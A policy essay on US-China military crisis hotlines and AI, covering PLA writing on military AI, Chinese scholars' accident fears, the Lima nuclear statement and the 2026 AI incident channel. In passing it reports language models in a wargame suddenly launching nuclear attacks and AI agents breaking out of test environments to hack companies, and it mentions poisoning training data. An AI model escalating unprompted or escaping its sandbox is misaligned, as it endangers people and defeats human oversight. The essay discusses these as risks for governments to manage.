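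The shared-interest view explains why the MMCA has survived for 28 years and why the calls of 2020 worked. Chad Sbragia, the Pentagon's China director at the time, made some of those calls, and Chinese officials told the Americans that the information was extremely important. But the view cannot explain why China cut its channels in August 2022.

American behavior complicates this test because Washington has also disrupted military contacts. It suspended them in 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square. In 2018, its sanctions on a PLA department led Beijing to cancel the second meeting of a crisis-prevention dialogue between the two countries' joint staffs.

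### Negotiating channels and using them

Freeman and McFarland find that China values negotiating communication channels with the United States more than using them. Beijing often suspends contacts in a crisis and bargains over new ones afterwards, because the bargaining helps repair relations. In their view, American officials should not take these negotiations as a sign that China wants to talk quickly in an emergency.

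They contrast this with the line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments used dozens of times. The Chinese cases are few. Chinese leaders were slow to respond in 1999 and 2001, but the Defense Telephone Link did not yet exist. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio requests for its return and then ignored them. Neither side seems to have tried the link. The clear failures to connect the defense chiefs were in 2022 and 2023, while the attempt in 2020 succeeded.

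The other half of the pattern, that new agreements follow crises, is also weaker than it looks. The presidential hotline came after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. But Freeman and McFarland tie the 2014 memoranda to a dispute over Chinese hackers in May of that year, and the rules of behavior are dated November 10, about six months later. Relations have been tense so often that almost any agreement will follow some dispute.

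Their main finding still holds, because the refusals came at the moments the link was built for. The events of 2026 also fit it so far. Beijing has been quick to promise a memorandum and hold meetings, but it has done so in a calm period, so the next emergency will be a better test of the finding than the signing.

Chinese experts told the Crisis Group that Beijing would answer calls in a "real crisis" and that its past silence is a poor guide to what it would do then. The two governments may disagree about what counts as a real crisis, since Beijing feared an attack in 2020 but not in 2023. Beijing might therefore leave calls unanswered early in a crisis that does not yet look serious to it. For example, it might see a collision between two aircraft as minor for the first few hours, while American commanders were already moving forces.

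### What Party control adds

Some of the delay comes from the way China is governed. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and Campbell writes that Party leaders see military diplomacy as a threat to their own control in a crisis. Senior American officers can usually decide for themselves whether to talk to a foreign counterpart, but Chinese officers cannot. An American request to speak with a Chinese officer over the telephone link goes first to the Office of International Military Cooperation, which has to get approval.

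A Chinese official who answers an American call has nothing to say until the top leaders have decided on a position. Freeman and McFarland add that this decision may take days, and that a junior official who talked to the Americans on his own could face charges of foreign influence. According to the Crisis Group, Chinese officials may also regard calling first as an admission of responsibility. If so, a government that sees itself as the victim would wait for the other side to call.

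This explains the first 12 hours in 2001 better than any of the four views. It also helps explain why the link worked in 2020. Fear of an American attack had been building since July, unofficial contacts between the two countries had already passed Chinese worries to the Pentagon, and there was time to schedule a call.

But centralized Party control can delay an answer without explaining every refusal. In two cases, the leadership apparently chose not to talk. Beijing knew about Pelosi's plans well before she landed, so its leaders had time to decide whether the generals should talk. In 2023 the defense ministry gave a public reason for rejecting Austin's call, which suggests that someone had made a decision.

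A better channel could help with the delays. Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist on global risks, for a text-only line, like the first one between Washington and Moscow. A junior Chinese officer could confirm to the Americans that a message had arrived without having to reply to it, and the leadership in Beijing would have time to read it and decide. The Crisis Group suggested a simpler change, shortening the 48 hours' notice for a call. If the memorandum contains either measure, it will be more useful than another promise to communicate.

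## Whether Chinese thinkers see AI danger as useful or as shared

Since 1998, the Chinese and American militaries have negotiated channels so that officers can explain what pilots, captains and commanders did. Artificial intelligence makes this harder, because a machine may do something that nobody ordered and its owners cannot quickly explain. A government that wants danger to keep American forces cautious might welcome the extra uncertainty, but it might also fear that uncertainty because its own machines can fail too.

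Most Chinese authors writing about military AI want its advantages for China and worry about accidents it could cause. But PLA authors write mainly about the advantages, while scholars writing for foreign readers focus mainly on the accidents.

### Faster decisions and better targeting

PLA writers call the adoption of AI "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*). It follows two earlier stages, in which the PLA acquired modern weapons and then connected them with information technology. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals with PLA ties. Many of the articles dealt with the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The writers want AI to combine data from sensors at sea, in the air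 and in space, coordinate groups of unmanned weapons and shorten the time before a strike. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, has described how such systems could make "instant kills" possible.

PLA writers also hope AI will help China pass the United States, not just catch up. *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The war with Iran made this look more urgent. In 2026, a commentary in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to move faster, according to Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

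These writings are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

### How AI changes deterrence

Some Chinese writers expect AI to become a means of *weishe* in its own right. In a chapter of *Modernizing Deterrence*, a 2023 collection from the National Bureau of Asian Research, Elsa Kania, an American specialist on PLA technology, quotes a PLA Daily commentary that predicted "intelligent deterrence" based on big data, military AI and swarms of unmanned weapons. A swarm can overwhelm a defense by numbers, and it can keep attacking after heavy losses because it has no single center to destroy. PLA authors also expect data about an opponent's politics and leaders to help them aim threats more precisely. That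 would help meet the textbook requirement that a deterrent message reach the right people quickly and accurately.

Ni Yongjie, a Taiwan specialist in Shanghai, has called for AI-based "smart deterrence" against the United States over the island. He said the Chinese military was studying the concept, according to Amber Wang's *Call for PLA to use AI for ‘smart deterrence’ against US*. Ni is a civilian, so his proposal does not show what the military has decided.

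AI could also threaten China's own deterrent. In July 2021, three authors wrote in PLA Daily that drone swarms would suit a preemptive attack on mobile missile launchers and missile submarines. In a passage that Kania quotes, they warned that this could produce "unilaterally guaranteed destruction", in which one side could destroy the other without suffering much retaliation. China's nuclear forces depend on such launchers and submarines, so the article described a danger to China at least as much as an opportunity. Kania points out that PLA writing on future weapons often leaves unclear whether the author fears a capability or wants it.

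In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a May 2026 survey of Chinese views, Yuan (2026) finds the same fear in more recent work. Chinese analysts expect AI to help American sensors find launchers on land and at sea, and to give American missile defenses more accurate warning. Yet the experts Yuan surveyed are generally confident that nuclear deterrence will hold. They expect nuclear states to protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building spares, and they think AI will change conventional war more than nuclear war.

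AI gives Beijing a reason to compete whether it feels strong or weak, because AI promises an advantage in a war over Taiwan and falling behind could expose China's missiles. But the argument that danger is useful is about accidents, and a drone swarm that threatens an American fleet is an ordinary deterrent if it does what its commander orders.

### A machine with the authority to fire

One PLA article comes close to applying that argument to AI. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page essay in PLA Daily, Rong and Hu (2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human intelligence, would be the ultimate deterrent. Both work at the PLA National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

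Rong and Hu asked whether humans should give AGI the authority to fire weapons. They wrote that without this authority, the deterrent effect "will be greatly diminished". They did not fully explain why, but they described AGI as fast, decisive and lacking empathy. An opponent could not count on such a machine to hesitate. In this respect, it would resemble Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance.

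The authors did not recommend that step. They asked whether people could leave life-and-death decisions to machines, and cited a wargaming experiment in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. They also doubted that humans could supervise an AI more intelligent than themselves, and concluded that AI must remain under human control.

Rong and Hu saw other ways AGI could make war more likely. Better intelligence might reduce miscalculation, but it might also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favors the attacker, striking first may be the best defense. These are dangers for any country that faces an AGI-equipped opponent, and Rong and Hu did not suggest that China could use them to restrain the United States. The essay's English translator found no visible follow-up from PLA writers, who moved on to practical questions such as procurement.

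### Errors, attacks and loss of control

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) put more weight on accidents. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, warns that as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may increasingly mistake malfunctions for deliberate attacks. She thinks cyber incidents between rivals that already distrust each other are especially easy to misread.

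Shorter decision time makes this worse. Qi Haotian, who teaches at Peking University, fears in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that a fast, automated battlefield could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation before commanders can contain it. Qi also worries that, in the short time leaders have, an AI system may give them biased advice, and an enemy may feed it false data or fake videos. If the weaker side doubts that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, it may feel pressure to use them before it loses them.

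The Chinese literature in Yuan's survey describes how an enemy might attack a nuclear command system by corrupting its training data, so that the system mistakes one object for another. Militaries sometimes use the same command networks for nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on the conventional side could look like the start of a nuclear first strike. Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua, writes in his Brookings essay that many Chinese scholars accept that AI makes militaries more efficient but fear that it makes accidental escalation more likely.

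Other fears have little to do with the balance between the two militaries. Xiao writes that AI could give small groups or individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same center, lists terrorist use and loss of control over advanced systems among the risks that no country can manage alone. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The newsletter also summarizes a May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly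 capabilities were advancing.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the Party and its regime as well as to international security. The 2025 white paper suggests what the risk to the regime might involve. Its section on cyberspace objects to the use of information technology to spread disinformation and instigate "color revolutions", Beijing's term for foreign-backed uprisings. AI can produce persuasive false material in very large quantities. This fear is a poor basis for cooperation, because the United States has no interest in protecting Communist Party rule and Beijing may suspect Washington of wanting to undermine it.

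### The official position

The Chinese government first put forward a position paper on military AI in December 2021. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) reports that Ambassador Li Song submitted it to a Geneva conference on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons.

In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts. It also called for weapons to remain under human control and for efforts to ensure that people could suspend them at any time.

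Much of the rest of the paper repeats familiar Chinese complaints. The ministry opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty and wanted governments to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, which would include American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The paper therefore combines a concern about accidents with the view that American conduct is the source of the danger.

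Later documents keep most of this language. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, a 2025 submission to the United Nations by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, added a proposal for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. The November 2025 white paper gave the subject more prominence. Mokry compared it with the arms control papers of 1995 and 2005 and found that its chapter on emerging fields, including AI, was new.

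The white paper's English text, posted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for human control over weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions". This suggests a worry about machines acting without orders, though a government that keeps tight political control of its army would also want to prevent unauthorized actions by people. The paper promises that China will not take part in an AI arms race, and says in the same sentence that China is advancing its "military intelligence" (meaning military AI) in line with its defense needs and global military trends.

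None of these passages proposes a way for two militaries to tell each other about an AI accident, or specifies what human control requires. It could mean that a person must approve each shot, or only that a person can switch the weapon off. Yuan calls Beijing's position "ambivalent" because China promotes rules for military AI but has declined to join declarations from the international summits on the responsible use of military AI. Some analysts think China wants to keep as much freedom as possible to compete with the United States, which also stayed out of the February 2026 declaration.

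### What officers write and what scholars tell foreigners

The PLA-linked journals in the RAND study contain much less about accidental war than the scholars' essays. Wang and colleagues found little in them about escalation, AI that escapes control, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The journals' authors worried instead about scarce data, commanders who do not understand AI, software backdoors and enemy attacks on PLA systems. Most of these problems might cause China to lose a war, and a military could address them without talking to its opponent.

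Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found more concern in a different sample of over 370 articles from PLA Daily. Their writers acknowledged malfunctions, biased data, loss of human control and unintended escalation. Writers may have more room for such questions in a general newspaper than in a technical journal. Wang and colleagues also caution that journal articles may not reflect what PLA units do.

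The scholars have reasons to stress shared danger. Xiao wrote her essay ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and wanted AI safety on the agenda. Her center and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, and people who organize such talks tend to believe in them. But Chinese specialists also discuss these dangers among themselves. Yuan's survey draws on many Chinese-language articles about AI and nuclear risk, some of them published several years before the recent diplomacy. The articles do not show whether the officers who buy and operate AI systems share the specialists' priorities.

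### A collision near a disputed reef

AI danger might help Beijing in a case like this one. Suppose China keeps an uncrewed patrol vessel near a reef that it and the Philippines both claim. A Philippine supply ship approaches, with an American destroyer a few miles behind. The supply ship turns to avoid a fishing boat. The patrol vessel's software misclassifies the turn as an attempt to get past, and the vessel moves to block the ship. Although nobody in Beijing ordered a ramming, the two collide and several Filipino sailors drown.

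Before the collision, uncertainty could have worked in Beijing's favor. A captain who knows that software is steering the other vessel cannot rely on it to swerve at the last moment, so he may keep his distance. American commanders might not send an escort at all. Beijing would also risk no Chinese crew, so it would have less to lose than in a close intercept by a fighter.

Beijing would not control the accident itself, but it could still use the danger as a threat. It could raise or lower the risk by sending more or fewer vessels, and foreign ships could avoid the risk by staying away from the reef.

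After the collision, Manila may call it an attack and ask for American help under the defense treaty. Chinese officers may not know whether a sensor failed, someone jammed the vessel's navigation signal or hackers took control of it, and they may suspect the Americans. Meanwhile, other uncrewed Chinese vessels move toward the collision because they are programmed to gather around an incident. This looks like a second attack to the destroyer's crew. If the Americans fire, it will look to Chinese commanders like an American hack followed by an American strike.

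Each side would have responded reasonably to what it saw, without intending what happened. The machines would have reacted within seconds, while Chinese officials would probably still be waiting for the leadership to decide on a position.

Qi's proposal would fit this case well. He wants a channel used only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without assigning blame. The two sides would use a short template to exchange the time of the incident, the area affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it. Beijing could report that nobody had ordered the maneuver and that it was halting the other vessels. The destroyer's crew could see them stop if Beijing had built in the means to suspend them at any time, as its 2021 position paper recommends.

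The seat-belt objection applies in principle even to this channel. If Washington expected a quick explanation after an accident, it might worry less about sending the destroyer. But the United States has a treaty commitment to the Philippines and would probably value the escort highly, so the channel would be more likely to make the trip safer than to prompt the United States to make it.

The objection fails completely when the danger is an error in a nuclear warning system. Even if American ships stayed away from every disputed reef, a Chinese computer could still report incoming missiles that did not exist. No American concession would remove that danger, so Beijing could not use it to bargain. This may be why Chinese scholars can readily call nuclear AI errors a common threat, whatever their government thinks of American patrols.

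### Cooperation or secrecy

Chinese authors draw two conclusions from such risks. Xiao argues that AI accidents threaten everyone, so the two governments should cooperate on narrow problems, for instance by improving communication about major incidents. But a government that explains an accident may have to reveal a weakness. In the reef case, Beijing might have to admit that its software confused a harmless turn with a threat, or that someone had deceived its sensors, and an American planner could use either fact in a later encounter.

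This resembles Wu Riqiang's account of why the weaker nuclear power keeps secrets, and AI may strengthen the case for secrecy. As American systems get better at finding missiles from scattered clues, China has more to lose by revealing one. PLA authors also see problems in their own military's data and commanders, which gives China another reason to reveal little.

Even scholars who favor talks accept some of this. Sun Chenghao thinks nuclear weapons are too sensitive, and trust too low, for much mutual transparency in the near term. He advises the two governments to build on principles they already share before attempting detailed military talks or technical cooperation. He also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to look for red lines both can accept. The newsletter that reported Fu Ying's appeal also includes the views of Cai Cuihong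 of Fudan University, who supports reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents but writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

The arguments for cooperation and for secrecy mostly concern different kinds of information. A message that a vessel malfunctioned and that its operators have stopped the other vessels reveals little about how the software works, whereas letting foreigners test the software would reveal a great deal. China could therefore accept incident notices and still refuse inspections, much as it could agree to a hotline without publishing the number of its warheads.

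Even a short notice would need information from the PLA. Qi's channel would work only if PLA officers were allowed to tell the Americans within minutes that a Chinese machine had failed, and these officers' professional journals pay little attention to escalation.

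## What the two governments have agreed on AI and what they have not

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Tariff negotiators from the two countries held the talks that led to the agreement, and there is no public sign that either side included military representatives. If Beijing is wary of hotlines because it generally distrusts American safety proposals, that distrust should show in the AI talks too. It did in 2024, but less clearly in 2026, when Washington was often the more reluctant side.

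### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held one session, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the session was held through diplomatic and science channels. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised what they saw as Chinese misuse of it. The Chinese side brought up American limits on exporting advanced chips to China and protested against what it called restrictions and suppression.

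China's complaint about chip limits resembles its demand that Washington change its conduct before military talks can go ahead, but it was more closely related to the subject of the talks. Arms sales to Taiwan have little to do with whether two pilots collide, whereas chip limits are meant to slow Chinese AI. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why he should discuss the shared dangers of a technology with a government that was trying to keep it from China. An American negotiator could answer that AI might help a terrorist make a weapon regardless of who sold the chips.

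Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the session produced no significant results, though the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. The governments held no second round and did not agree to resume formal AI talks until May 2026.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that statement, along with a vaguer one about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

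Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun before Geneva. He admits it looks like "low-hanging fruit", since hardly anyone wants AI to control nuclear weapons. But he describes the Chinese as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to the statement with Washington would show that Beijing differed from Moscow.

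Sullivan does not explain the skepticism, but Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Beijing may see ambitious AI deals, such as a pause in training new models, as a covert way to contain China's rise. That would fit Wu Riqiang's account of a weaker power that expects limits to hold it back. But the nuclear statement limited almost nothing, so either Beijing was suspicious of harmless proposals too, or Russia was the bigger obstacle. Sullivan's account does not settle which, and as the official responsible for the policy, he had some reason to stress how hard the agreement was to get.

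The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information on which a leader would base it. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. An AI warning system could wrongly report 50 incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond could order a launch. Both governments would have kept their word because a human made the decision, even though a software error started the nuclear war.

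Nobody can check whether either side is keeping to the statement. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, which leave detectable signs, but cannot easily count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do.

Xi agreed to the sentence four months after Beijing suspended the nuclear consultations over arms sales to Taiwan, even though the sales had continued. That timing fits poorly with the view that American conduct must change first. Perhaps Beijing treats a statement by two presidents differently from a meeting of arms control officials, who might have asked about silos and warheads.

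### Declarations on military AI

China has been more selective about texts that other countries drafted. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, China and the United States both joined a general call to action. The United States also presented its own declaration there, which asks militaries to test AI systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries later endorsed the declaration, but China did not.

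The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action", which the United States endorsed but China did not. Neither country joined the declaration from the third summit, in Spain in February 2026.

None of these texts is binding, and much of their content is close to what China proposed in its 2021 position paper. The Seoul blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the blueprint, but it accepted a sentence on the same subject in Lima two months later.

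Two differences could explain this. The Seoul wording was broader and, like the Pentagon's, covered actions that inform a nuclear decision. Also, Xi was one of two leaders issuing a statement in Lima, while in Seoul China would have been one of about 60 countries signing a text that the United States already supported. It is unclear from the record which difference mattered more. Either way, making a text non-binding is not enough to win China's agreement.

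Chinese officials give a different reason for caution about such declarations. On November 16, 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that nobody should form closed, exclusive blocs in AI or draw lines by ideology, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The objection fits a ten-country declaration better than the REAIM summits, since China attended them and signed the first text.

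### A dialogue run by trade officials

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this a few days later and called the countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The governments described the purpose of the talks differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China's announcement gave no details of the agenda. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a wider interest in safety.

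Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to begin. On September 20, he and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI part of the meeting in one sentence. China's Commerce Ministry later described the AI part as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

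According to Fudan University's analysis, this arrangement makes practical sense because the trade teams meet often and their channel is fairly stable. The analysis also predicts that the AI talks will lean toward trade matters, including export controls. Chinese officials had to change the subject to raise chips in Geneva, but chips are already on the agenda in a trade negotiation.

The arrangement leaves out the two defense ministries, at least publicly. Xinhua's Chinese-language reports name some of the officials who sat with Xi at his later meetings with Trump. The September list included He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Cai Qi, a senior Party official. The November list added Huang Kunming, the Party secretary of Guangdong province. Neither list names a military officer, but both end with "and others", so one could have been present.

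The AI talks are a poor test of whether Beijing finds danger useful, because discussing terrorists and commercial AI models does not make American patrols safer.

### The incident channel

When Bessent met He in New York, American officials proposed a dialogue that would let each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Lonergan quotes Bessent as explaining that "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" needed to become more open with each other. Trump and Xi approved the idea when Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments announced it on September 26.

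The Chinese wording below comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and the American wording from the White House fact sheet that Lonergan quotes.

| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Artificial intelligence" | "Super Intelligence" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss "AI-related risks and benefits" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" |
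| Next exchange | "in November" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel | For "AI-related incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts are nearly identical in substance, which makes them much better evidence than a claim by one side. The clearest disagreement is over the term "super intelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people but which the Trump administration uses for AI in general. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials have kept saying "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's Chinese account of the November meeting uses both terms, with Xi speaking of *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) and Trump of *chaoji zhineng* (super intelligence).

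Neither text defines an incident or specifies how serious one has to be, how soon a government has to report it, or whether that government has to answer questions. The obvious examples are cases like the ones Kimmel mentions, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies. If a Chinese model did this to an American hospital, Washington would want to know quickly whether Beijing had ordered it. As of November 17, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

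Lonergan classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure. It has no means of verification or enforcement, and it does not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them. A government worried about being held back would therefore have little to fear from it.

According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the September statements list the AI channel separately from the planned memorandum on military crisis communication. An accident with an uncrewed patrol vessel could fall under either, because it could involve both a collision at sea and a software failure. Unless the two governments decide beforehand which channel to use, an American warning could reach a Chinese trade official who would have to ask the PLA what had happened.

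Xi also pressed his complaint about chips during the visit, more politely than his diplomats had in Geneva. In Xinhua's Chinese account, he said that both countries were major AI powers and that each should use its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He added that the two sides could continue their dialogue and that people must keep control of the technology.

### Shenzhen and the claim about military decisions

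Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

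The Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's "safety risks" and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted. It does say the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability". The account does not mention testing methods, the incident channel or military decisions.

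The day after the meeting, Bessent made a much broader claim, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes all three versions.

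The versions would have very different effects. If a Chinese commander ordered a swarm of drones to attack ships in the Taiwan Strait and software chose each target, the swarm would comply with Bessent's last version because a human launched the operation. It would break the first version because nobody took part in the decision to hit a particular ship. A warship's automatic gun would also break the first version if it shot down an incoming missile before any sailor had time to approve the shot. Both militaries want fast automated weapons, so neither is likely to accept the first version if it means what it appears to.

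No written statement from either government contains any of these promises. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may have been describing a real conversation, or he may have stretched Xi's general remark about human control, which presumably covers weapons too. Until Beijing publishes something similar, the statement from Lima remains the firmer commitment, even though it covers only nuclear weapons.

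### Whether the November exchange took place

Both September texts included a promise of another round of the AI dialogue, but neither government appears to have announced that one took place in November. Chinese officials had already been vague about the next round. On October 8, a reporter asked Mao Ning when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

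The two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. Bessent and He Lifeng both attended it, and Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Alternatively, the governments may have met quietly or missed the date. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A report on the dialogue there would be the simplest way to show that it exists.

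### American reluctance

In September, Trump said he did not want to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, The Straits Times reported. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

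The roles seem only partly reversed from the military talks, in which Washington usually asks for rules and Beijing objects. Trump rejected global rules but not the bilateral channel, which his own officials had proposed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short item from a news aggregator, reports that he and Xi agreed on some minimum measures. Xi also risked little by appealing for safeguards, since he could expect Trump to refuse anything that slowed American companies.

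Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also covered data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Beijing went ahead with the meeting, and Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI. Beijing therefore seems to treat chip controls as a grievance it can negotiate over, and Taiwan as closer to a condition for talking.

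Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using online. Beijing may therefore find it harder than he does to separate the understanding from competition.

### What specialists think is feasible

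Kimmel polled 13 people for his ChinaTalk article about which AI topics the two governments could usefully discuss. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 talks about it. They rated each of twelve topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and once for value in reducing serious risks.

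Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already agreed once. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries rely on. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

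When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four areas came out ahead:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- controls on what models can do in biology
- dangers from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel found the participants through his own professional contacts and referrals, so the results show how some experienced people think but cannot represent a whole profession. The former officials were also all Americans, and their pessimism is better evidence about past talks than about what Beijing would accept now. Still, the three non-nuclear areas involve dangers that neither government can use against the other. The threat of a terrorist with a new virus, for example, would not make American captains more careful near Hainan. The three areas also match Bessent's stated aim for the dialogue.

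The governments can use unofficial talks to test ideas. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. Participants in the long-running talks between Tsinghua University and Brookings have compared how each side uses key terms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks official cooperation could begin with narrow topics such as terminology. She also suggests scenario exercises, run jointly or in parallel, and exchanges on how to evaluate a model's safety.

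Translation is part of the difficulty, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the English version of his Shenzhen remarks on the Chinese government's website, Xi warns of AI's "safety risks", while Xinhua's English service has "security risks". An American might take the first to mean a model that behaves unpredictably and the second to mean a foreign attack. Kimmel similarly notes that Xi's call in July for "secure and controllable" AI could refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology from foreign threats.

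China and the United States have not settled what "human control" requires, so their agreement on it could fail because of a vague term, as an earlier one did. In 2015, they agreed not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their own companies. According to Kimmel, neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the deal did not last.

### An MMCA for AI

One proposal would model a military AI dialogue on the MMCA talks about safety at sea. The two militaries could meet once a year to review accidents and near misses involving uncrewed or automated systems, and agree on what to tell each other when something goes wrong. Working officers would attend instead of ministers, which might help the dialogue survive political disputes, as the MMCA talks did in November 2024.

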